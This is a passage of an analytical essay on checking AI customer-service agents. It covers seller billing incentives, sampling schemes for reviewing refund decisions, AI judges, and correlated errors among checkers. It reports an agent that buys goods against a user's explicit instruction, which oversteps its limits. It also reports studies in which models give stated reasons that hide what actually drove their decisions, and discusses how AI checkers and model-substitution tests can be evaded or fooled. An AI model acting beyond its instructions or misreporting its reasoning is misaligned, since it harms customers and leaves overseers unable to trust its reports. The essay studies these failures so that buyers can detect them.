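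Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* concedes that definitions of a resolution vary wildly between sellers. A single seller can also change its definition. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that, since May, the automated resolution rate shown to buyers has included contained as well as verified resolutions. If, of 100 conversations, ten are small talk, 20 go to staff, 25 are contained and 45 are verified, the reported rate rises from 45% to 70% even though the agent's work hasn't changed. Zendesk warned buyers about the increase and recalculated up to two years of old figures, and it still bills only for verified cases. But a manager who compares the new rate with an old printed report, or with another seller's rate, could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

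### How the paid rate can rise while answers get worse

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a month and its seller bills $0.99 whenever a customer leaves without asking for more help. The seller then switches to a cheaper model that passes fewer cases to staff and writes more convincing replies. With either model, 90% of customers who get a correct answer leave satisfied and the rest ask for more help. The share of customers who give up silently after a wrong answer rises from 50% to 70%.

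| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to staff at once | 300 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 630 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 70 | 300 |
| Correct answers billed | 567 | 540 |
| Wrong answers billed | 35 | 210 |
| Paid resolution rate | 60.2% | 75.0% |
| Seller's income from these cases | $596 | $743 |

The agent now gives fewer correct answers and more than four times as many wrong ones, yet the seller earns about $147 more and spends less on computing. The agent looks better in the shop's reports, even though wrong answers have risen from 6% to 28% of the cases the shop pays for.

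A check like Zendesk's would reduce this reward but might not remove it. Suppose all the correct answers pass the check, along with a share *a* of the silently accepted wrong ones. The seller then bills for 567 + 35*a* cases with the old version and 540 + 210*a* with the new one. The new version earns more whenever *a* is above 27/175, or about 15%, so the check would have to catch roughly 85% of these wrong answers to stop the switch from raising the seller's income, even without counting the cheaper computing.

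The seller doesn't have to intend any of this, because a team that tries several models and keeps the one with the highest resolution rate would choose the new version. OpenAI, which supplies models to Zendesk, reports that Zendesk weighs response time, cost and quality when it chooses a model, and tracks the resolution rate once the model is in use. Zendesk also runs offline tests, which could reveal the fall in correct answers if they include cases like the kettle question, paired with the right answers.

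The fee can also depend on the agent's own judgement. Fin's version for sales teams decides whether a potential customer meets the buyer's criteria. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a charge of $9.99 for each person the agent qualifies and $0.99 for each one it rejects. The seller therefore earns about ten times as much when the agent qualifies a doubtful case as when it rejects one. The buyer has better protection here than in refund work, because its salespeople will soon talk to the people who qualified. They won't meet the good prospects the agent rejected, but the fee gives the seller no reason to reject those.

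### When sellers have reason to do good work

A seller who hopes to keep a contract for years has more to lose than one who sells once, so repeat business protects a shop against faults it can notice, such as slow replies or a rude tone. It protects the shop much less against wrong refusals, because a shop that never discovers them will renew the contract anyway.

Reputation had the same weakness in the 2011 experiment. When no rule applied and buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. But sellers undertreated serious problems about as often as before (56%, compared with 53%). Buyers trusted sellers more but did not get better repairs, and sellers' average profit rose from 2.7 to 3.2 points. Reputation did more when buyers could also see which repair they got and choose between sellers. Undertreatment then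 fell to 36%, compared with 60% when buyers could see the repair but could neither recognise sellers nor choose between them.

When GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers with no rules, reputation could help or hurt the buyers. When the sellers were self-interested, the four buyers together earned $160 over 16 rounds if they couldn't recognise sellers and $55 if they could, compared with $102 for staying out. When the sellers had no stated goal, recognising them raised the buyers' total from $103 to $184.

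In both studies, buyers knew only their own history with a seller. Shared reputations may work better. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but letting them diagnose the problem themselves did not. Shops that pooled their complaints about an agent might spot a pattern that none could see alone. But if they can't recognise wrong refusals, their ratings will mostly reflect the agent's speed and tone.

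A seller can also protect its reputation in ways that harm buyers. In the 2024 experiments by Erlei and Meub, skilled experts diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time and less skilled ones 50%. Both could pay for an algorithmic aid that raised their accuracy to as much as 90%. When they would meet the same buyers again, the skilled experts bought the aid significantly less often, apparently because they feared it would make them look unskilled. Similarly, if buyers compare refund agents by how many cases they handle alone, a seller may be reluctant to let its agent pass difficult claims to staff.

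Large buyers can afford to test agents. A bank that runs thousands of old cases through an agent may force its seller to improve it, but small shops benefit only if the seller gives them the same version instead of reserving the better one for the bank. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's family member. Physicians may simply want fewer operations, but the figures are also consistent with experts treating informed customers differently.

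Buyers are getting better tools to detect a swapped model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that uses only the model's replies. Its estimate of substitution was 0.53 when the seller had used a different model, but 0.04 when the seller had slightly changed how randomly the same model chose its words. A careful cheat would swap the model on only a few requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the hardest and economically most relevant case, because the seller saves money while most replies stay genuine. Its method compares the replies with those of the advertised model running on the tester's own computer, which requires a copy that sellers of closed models don't hand out. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* adds that a seller might try to evade benchmark tests, so a buyer should hide its test questions among ordinary requests. Even a perfect test of this kind would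 show only which model decided the claim, not whether the decision was correct.

Agents are easier to check than mechanics and physicians because a buyer can log everything an agent read and did, and give exactly the same case to a competing agent the same afternoon. Two garages never examine a car in quite the same state. A log alone offers little more than the verifiability that failed in the laboratory, because it records what the agent did but not what the case needed. Anthropic's market for used belongings suggested that overall impressions aren't reliable either. Comparison works best on single decisions, when the buyer has the logs and someone can look up the facts. If two agents disagree about the kettle, an employee can settle it by checking the shop's returns policy.

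## How many decisions should a buyer check, and what is it worth?

The buyer has to pay for the staff time spent checking decisions. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. At the earlier figures of £20 per wrong decision and £5 per review, the errors cost £400 a day and checking every decision would cost £10,000, so the shop can only afford to check a sample.

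### Will checking stay expensive?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work faster than the cost of checking it. In their formulas, doubling the available computing power halves the cost of automating a task. The cost of checking a task depends on people instead:

cost of checking = w × t ÷ S

Here w is the checker's wage, S is her stock of experience, and t is the feedback delay, the time until we know whether a decision was right. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, but a venture capital investment can take years to succeed or fail. Catalini and colleagues count a long delay as a cost even if the review takes minutes, because the checker stays responsible for the decision until the result arrives.

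Experience reduces the cost of a check because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it, but experts also charge more. If one checker has twice the experience of another and earns three times as much, her checks cost 1.5 times as much. Experts may become scarcer, since people gain experience by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect more tasks to fall into a "runaway risk zone", where agents are cheap to use and a check costs more than the firm is willing to pay.

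This theory comes from a working paper and derives the gap from assumptions about costs, not measurements of them. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's summary published by MIT's business school, reports one of the figures behind the argument, which is that coding tools' accuracy on SWE-bench rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. That figure shows how fast agents improved, but not how the cost of checking them changed.

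There are good reasons to doubt that checking will stay so expensive. Reviewers often don't have to wait for the outcome of a decision. They can tell today that the shop owed a refund on day 45, whatever the customer does next year. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to understand fully. Better records also save time. If the shop stores the order, the terms and the messages with each decision, a 20-minute review might take two minutes and cost 50p.

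AI systems can also do some of the checking. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes language models that judge large volumes of work quickly and cheaply, and newer ones that gather missing evidence before judging. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the newer GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in only 68.34% of 39,716 comparisons between AI answers. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes. Catalini and colleagues add that an AI checker may share the agent's blind spots, so cheap checks can create false confidence.

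### Who gains when nobody checks?

The person who could check a decision often doesn't pay for the errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the AI system and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. These are the model's symbols and default values, for an employee whose manual work costs her 2.5 units of effort:

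| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_w | Chance that the employee gets the task right by hand | 0.75 |
| p_a | Chance that the AI system gets it right | 0.65 |
| C_w | Employee's cost of doing the task by hand | 2.5 |
| b_W, ℓ_W | Employee's benefit from success and loss from failure | 8 and 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | Employer's benefit from success and loss from failure | 14 and 12 |
| ξ | Share of the employee's costs that the employer bears | 0.3 |
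| s | Effort spent on checking, which costs the employee s | 0 to 1 |
| α | Employee's checking ability | Varies |
| φ | Share of the AI system's errors that she catches | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |

Using the AI system itself costs nothing. If the employee works by hand, her utility, or overall gain, is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2. If she hands the task over unchecked, it is 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. She gains because the effort she saves is worth more to her than what she loses through extra mistakes. The employer's utility falls from 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 to 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9.

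With checking, the chance of a right result is p_a + (1 − p_a)φp_w, and the employee's cost is s + (1 − p_a)φC_w. If her checking ability is 1, her best choice is an effort of about 0.68, which catches 58% of the AI system's errors. Both sides then do better than they did without AI:

| What the employee does | Right results | Employee's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
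| Uses AI unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI and checks, with ability 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

At lower ability, the choice that is best for the employee can hurt the employer. Below an ability of about 0.18, checking isn't worth it to her, so she doesn't check. Between about 0.18 and 0.37 she does check, but she catches too few errors to bring the employer back to 6.75. So an employer can see its staff checking and still be worse off than before it introduced AI.

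A better AI system can also leave the employer worse off. Suppose an employee is poor at checking but works fast, so doing a task by hand lowers her utility by only 1. Manual work gives her a utility of 3.5 and handing the task over would give her 3.1, so she does it herself. If the AI system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, handing over gives her 3.8 and she switches. The employer's utility then drops from 7.2 to 6.2, because she was right 75% of the time when she did the task by hand.

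Huang and colleagues chose the default values to make such effects visible, so the exact thresholds don't apply to any real firm. They also show how a firm might estimate the model's quantities, using data on one clinician who read X-rays. Out of 38 cases, the AI system got 14 completely right, the clinician alone 17, and the clinician with the AI system 15. Under their model, these results imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors, but that estimate rests on a single extra case. They had also left out the few cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because their model doesn't allow for them.

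One remedy is to pay employees for checking. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the ability at which the first employee starts to check from 0.18 to 0.14. But the employer would have to observe her effort, and she could work hard without catching errors, like the programmers who ran useless checks on a coding agent's work. The shop could instead add some deliberately wrong refund decisions to each reviewer's pile and reward her for finding them. This would also show what share of errors she catches, although invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

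### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks n randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is close to 3/n. After 300 clean checks, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But an agent just below that limit would still make almost 20 wrong decisions a day. Finding one error raises the bound to about 4.7/n:

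| Random checks | Upper bound with no errors found | Upper bound with one error found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The number of decisions a buyer needs to check hardly depends on how many the system makes. A random sample of 300 estimates the error rate almost as precisely for three million decisions as for 30,000. This weakens the argument that human checking can't keep up with agents, at least if the buyer only wants to know the error rate, since sampling doesn't correct wrong decisions that nobody checked.

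Comparing two good agents takes many more checks. If their error rates are a and b, the usual formula for the number of checks per agent is

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Telling a 10% error rate from a 20% one takes about 200 checks of each agent. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 checks of each, even though one agent still makes twice as many mistakes as the other. Those checks would cost the shop £23,000.

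The shop can avoid most of this cost by giving both agents the same 2,300 claims. When two agents agree on a yes-or-no decision, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can show which is better. If they never make the same mistake, they will disagree on about 3% of the claims, or about 70. Checking those claims costs £350 and measures the difference in the agents' accuracy exactly as well as reviewing all 4,600 decisions. To learn how often both are wrong, the shop still needs to check a random sample of the claims on which they agree.

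### What regular checks are worth

A one-off sample can't detect a fault that starts the following week. In the earlier example of slow complaints, a fault caused 1,800 wrong decisions in 90 days, which cost £36,000 at £20 each. Regular random checks would find such a fault sooner.

If the shop checks m of its N daily decisions, it catches about one in every N/m wrong decisions. With five checks a day, that is one in 400, so a fault causes about 400 wrong decisions on average before a reviewer sees one, which takes 20 days at an error rate of 1%. Those wrong decisions cost the shop £8,000, and a year of checks costs £9,125. With one such fault a year, the total is about £17,000, less than half of what the shop would lose by waiting for complaints.

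More checks shorten the delay but cost more. If there are f faults a year, each wrong decision costs L and each check costs c, the yearly cost is 365cm + fNL/m. It is lowest when

m = √(fNL ÷ 365c)

For the shop, this is √(1 × 2,000 × 20 ÷ 1,825), or 4.7 checks a day. If the agent made four times as many decisions, the best number of checks would only double.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error and that the shop fixes the fault as soon as she finds an error. If she treats the first wrong refusal as a one-off, the delay gets longer. The calculation also ignores complaints, which may expose some faults before a check does. If the agent never develops a fault, the shop still spends £9,125 a year on checks, much as it would on insurance.

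A decision that could be disastrous on its own needs a different rule, because finding the mistake afterwards doesn't help. The shop should check such a decision before the agent acts, using the same comparison of costs as for passing difficult cases to staff. If the chance of error is 1% and a check costs £5, the shop should check every decision where a mistake would cost more than £500.

### Checking more where more is at stake

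A simple random sample mostly contains ordinary cases. Suppose that in a month an agent decides 9,500 small claims, where a mistake costs £40, and 500 large ones, where a mistake costs £400. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten large claims. The shop can check 100 of each kind instead:

| Claims | Decided | Checked | Wrong in the sample | Decisions each check stands for | Estimated wrong decisions | Estimated loss |
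|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 95 | 190 | £7,600 |
| Large | 500 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 | £20,000 |

The reviewers found 12 errors in 200 checks, or 6%, but that figure overstates the error rate because large claims are overrepresented in the sample. The shop corrects for this by multiplying each error by the number of decisions it represents, which gives an estimate of 240 wrong decisions out of 10,000, or 2.4%. This works like the earlier correction for estimating the results of a new refund policy from old records.

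The estimated losses show why the extra checks are worth making. Large claims are only 5% of the decisions, but they account for 72% of the loss. To estimate the total loss as precisely as possible, the shop should make the number of checks in each group proportional to

number of decisions × loss per error × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's error rate. With these figures, the best division is 94 small claims and 106 large ones, very close to an equal split. The shop won't know the error rates in advance, but it can start with a guess and adjust the split each month.

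This method makes the estimate for small claims less certain. A third error among them would add another 95 wrong decisions to the estimate and raise the overall error rate from 2.4% to 3.35%. The shop can also check a larger share of claims that look suspicious, such as long disputes or unusually fast refusals, as long as it records each claim's chance of selection. Every group should have some chance of selection, because reweighting can't account for errors in cases that nobody checks.

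### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

So far the reviewer has always been right. Suppose an AI checker examines all 10,000 of a month's decisions, catches 80% of the wrong ones, and also flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 800 decisions, or 8%. The true error rate is then

(flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (8% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 4%

The counts confirm this. The checker flags 320 of the 400 wrong decisions and 480 of the 9,600 correct ones, or 800 in total. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

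The flags also help the shop find individual errors. Reviewing all 800 flagged decisions costs £4,000. Because 40% of them are wrong, the review finds 320 errors, at £12.50 each. If the shop can still prevent a £20 loss from each error, it saves £6,400. Reviewing the other 9,200 decisions would cost £575 for each error found. The shop should still review a few of them at random, because otherwise it won't learn which errors the checker misses.

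When errors are rare, the corrected error rate is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 8% flag rate would imply an error rate of 2.7%, and if it were 4%, 5.3%. Experts would have to review about 1,800 correct decisions to know the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point. If they reviewed 1,800 random decisions instead, they would know the agent's error rate to within about 0.9 points without using the AI checker.

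Lee and colleagues worked out when an AI checker improves the estimate. They compared two ways of using the same number of expert judgements: to measure the AI checker's mistakes and then correct its verdicts on unlimited cases, or to measure the agent's error rate directly. For a checker that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, their formula gives these requirements:

| Share of the agent's decisions that are correct | Accuracy the checker needs to beat experts alone |
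|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 96% | 97% |
| 99% | 99% |

So a better agent needs a better checker. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on users' votes from Chatbot Arena. None was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The correction can also fail if the shop reuses it for a different agent. Suppose the seller changes the underlying model, and the new version explains its wrong refusals so well that the AI checker catches only half of its errors. If 6% of its decisions are wrong, the checker flags 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 5% = 7.7% of decisions. If the shop still used the old catch rate of 80%, it would calculate an error rate of 3.6% and conclude that the new version was better than the old one, whose error rate was 4%.

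*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. The key measure is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with apparently high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's reliability separately for each model before trusting any comparison.

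### Combining AI judgements with expert ones

The shop doesn't have to choose between a few expert judgements and many AI ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way of combining them in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Experts check a random sample, and the AI checker judges both the sample and all the other cases. The shop then uses the AI verdicts to correct for an unusually good or bad sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a weight, λ, for the AI verdicts. For error rates, it is

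estimate = E + λ × (F − G)

where E is the error rate that the experts found in their sample, G is the AI checker's flag rate in the same sample, and F is its flag rate in all the other cases.

Suppose experts check 500 of the shop's 10,000 claims and find 22 errors, or 4.4%. The AI checker flags 9% of these 500 claims but 8% of the other 9,500, so the experts' sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than average. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 4.4% + 0.4 × (8% − 9%) = 4.0%.

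The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even if the AI checker is biased, because the bias affects F and G equally. The choice of λ affects only the estimate's precision. If the checker catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct decisions, a λ of 0.4 makes the 500 expert checks about as informative as 700 without AI. Avoiding 200 expert reviews saves £1,000, so using the AI checker saves money overall only if each AI judgement costs less than 10p. A checker that caught 95% of errors and flagged 1% of correct decisions would make the 500 checks about as informative as 1,700.

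With λ = 1, as in the original method, using the weaker checker would make the 500 checks only as informative as about 330. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing λ from the data. If the AI verdicts are useless, λ should be close to zero, which leaves the experts' own result. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of expert judgements needed. It warns that treating AI verdicts as expert ones leads people to plan samples that are too small.

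Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the expert-checked cases contain a different share of errors from the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction, they argue, remains valid as long as the AI checker's catch and false-alarm rates stay the same. The shop can avoid that bias by drawing a new random sample for its experts each month. If it has only an old collection of checked claims, the Rogan–Gladen correction is safer.

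Random selection matters here too, because the simple formula no longer works if experts look only at the claims that the AI checker flagged. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods that use earlier results to choose which cases experts see next, and adjust the estimate to account for that selection.

### When experts disagree

All of these methods treat the expert's verdict as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that experts either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. In practice, the estimate can depend on who checks the decisions. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts on executives' decisions, concedes that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

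When errors are rare, two reviewers can agree on most decisions yet disagree about most of the ones either calls wrong. Suppose they each judge the same 100 refund decisions and each find five wrong, but only two of these are the same. They agree on 94 decisions but disagree on six of the eight that either of them called wrong, and the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

The shop should find out why the reviewers disagree before it settles on a number. If one reviewer misread a date, the order record will show who is right. If the returns policy is unclear, the manager needs to decide what it means and write that down, and the case shouldn't count against the agent. Sometimes both choices are reasonable, as with the wedding present returned on day 61, so the agent was right whichever it chose. A third reviewer's vote would decide all of these cases, but it could hide a gap in the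 policy that will cause more disputes next month.

Even careful reviewers reject some good work, as the software maintainers did when they accepted only 68% of the human changes. If the shop's reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct decisions, a perfect agent will appear to have a 2% error rate. A second reviewer who rechecks every rejection would remove many of these false errors but wouldn't catch the errors the first reviewer missed, so the estimate would tend to be too low. The second reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the approved decisions, without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

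## Can the agent's own account or another AI system replace human checking?

At £5 a review, the kitchen shop can afford to have people check only a small share of its agent's decisions. But it already has a log of what the agent did and a written reason for each refusal, and it could have a second AI system look at every decision for a few pence.

### What a payment record proves

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from her account, the agent's provider has one of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer took the order because the agent presented a valid access token,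 which is data that a system accepts as proof of permission. The customer may have approved that token weeks earlier for purchases in general.

Luitel proposes linking the records in these steps:

1. The agent's provider turns the request into explicit limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the customer approves them.
2. The provider digitally signs a record that ties these limits to her account, the agent and this one task.
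3. A reference number for the task travels with every request the agent makes.
4. At checkout, the retailer verifies the signature and compares the purchase with the limits. In this case it would block the order.
5. Each company files its part under the same reference number, in a form that reveals later changes.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, already meets some of these requirements. It creates records of the limits the user approved and of what each participant saw, though it doesn't determine who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user to keep records in real time, but wouldn't expressly require those records to be linked across companies. NIST's draft plan of February 2026 starts with agents that work inside one organisation and leaves consumer agents for later.

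Suppose the customer had allowed the purchase, and the agent paid $29 for a shirt that another shop sells for $19. Every signature is valid and the price is within her limit, but the agent still made a bad choice. The kettle refusal is similar. A perfect log would show that the agent had authority to refuse claims, looked up the returns period, found 30 days and applied it.

Records can therefore prove that a decision was wrong if it broke a limit, but not that a decision within the limits was right. They do make that much easier for someone else to check. A customer who sees that the agent searched three shops can try a fourth, and an employee who sees "30 days" in the log can compare it with the terms. Dated records also preserve what the agent could have known at the time, which people need in order to judge its decision fairly.

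### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they led to it. A chain of thought can be persuasive without meeting this standard.

A faithful explanation can also describe a wrong decision. "I refused because the returns period is 30 days" is a true account of why the agent refused the kettle's return, and it is useful because anyone who knows the terms will see the mistake. If something else had caused the refusal and the agent had then written a sensible-sounding reason, the reviewer would see no mistake in it.

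Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion of an answer. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites an earlier study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

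A shop that sees only the agent's message to the customer may miss most of what the full reasoning would reveal. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers classify cases. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint when comparing its answer with the hinted one, even if the hint did not influence its reasoning.

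In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions closer to those that buyers delegate. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, and looked for differences that changed the decision but were not cited as a justification in the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When that mention changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one version and acceptable in the other. A manager who read only one of the two explanations would have found a reasonable financial argument.

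Stated reasons can also contradict the information the model was given. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing. When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of runs, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but three other models showed no clear effect. All of these models were far weaker than the ones companies now sell as agents.

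A buyer can test a stated reason in the same way, by changing the fact that supposedly mattered and running the case again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated such tests. Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating system changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. An investigation cost about $1 to $2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predict the results of such tests, so for now it seems better to rerun the case than to rely on those tools.

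If the refund agent says it refused a claim because of the date, the shop can change the date and see whether the agent still refuses. A second refusal would show that the reason was incomplete, though it might still be true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing. Their assets are above the limit and they own a suitable home, and either fact alone bars them. A model explained only that their assets were too high, so if they reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused again.

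Arunkumar V asked 20 models to explain refusals of this kind, most of which had several independent reasons. Among explanations that fully named at least one correct reason, 37% cited nothing the applicant could change to get a different result. An AI judge that checked only whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations. A strong judge did detect the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The leading models named enough reasons in 92–99% of cases, so this weakness is mostly found in cheaper models.

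### When checking is easier than deciding

A second AI system can ignore the agent's reasons and examine the decision itself. It might recalculate a refund, search for a cheaper supplier or look for flaws in a plan. This makes most sense when checking is easier than deciding. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 might have to try dividing it by 23 primes, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

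Computer-checked proofs have the same advantage on a much larger scale. Finding a proof may take thousands of attempts, but the checker only has to check the steps of the finished proof, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result.

A second AI system is often better at exposing a bad decision than at certifying a good one, because few business decisions come with anything like a proof. To confirm that an agent chose the cheapest supplier, for example, the system has to repeat the search, but it can show that the agent was wrong by finding one cheaper quote.

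If people disagree about the standard itself, the checker loses even this advantage. Asking a second AI system whether it would refund the wedding present returned on day 61 only adds another opinion.

Missing facts are a problem even when the standard is clear. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI reviewers check them. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. A refund checker has the same difficulty if the system fails to load a customer's photo and the file doesn't show that she sent one.

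*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms, which Litvak did not, by giving AI reviewers unaltered papers in astrophysics and machine learning. A panel judged the flags and found that fewer than 10% were clearly false for most of the systems. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments. Mathematics should be easiest to check when a proof checker can test each step, but these reviewers were reading ordinary equations and text without one.

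### When two checkers make the same mistake

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong decisions and the shop runs two AI checkers over them, each of which misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the second checker catches 90 of the 100 errors the first one missed, leaving ten undetected. If they miss the same errors, the second checker catches none of the 100.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between:

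share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 10%, the formula becomes 1% + ρ × 9%:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

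Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open models on true and false statements and found that the models' errors had average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.4. At a correlation of 0.3, almost four times as many errors would get past both checkers as the shop would expect if the checkers erred independently. In some tests, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false.

Choosing the second checker from a different company helped little. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A more accurate second checker may therefore help more than one that differs more from the first.

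Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that they often made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Models acting as judges therefore overrated weaker models, accepting mistakes they would have made themselves.

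Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

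With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

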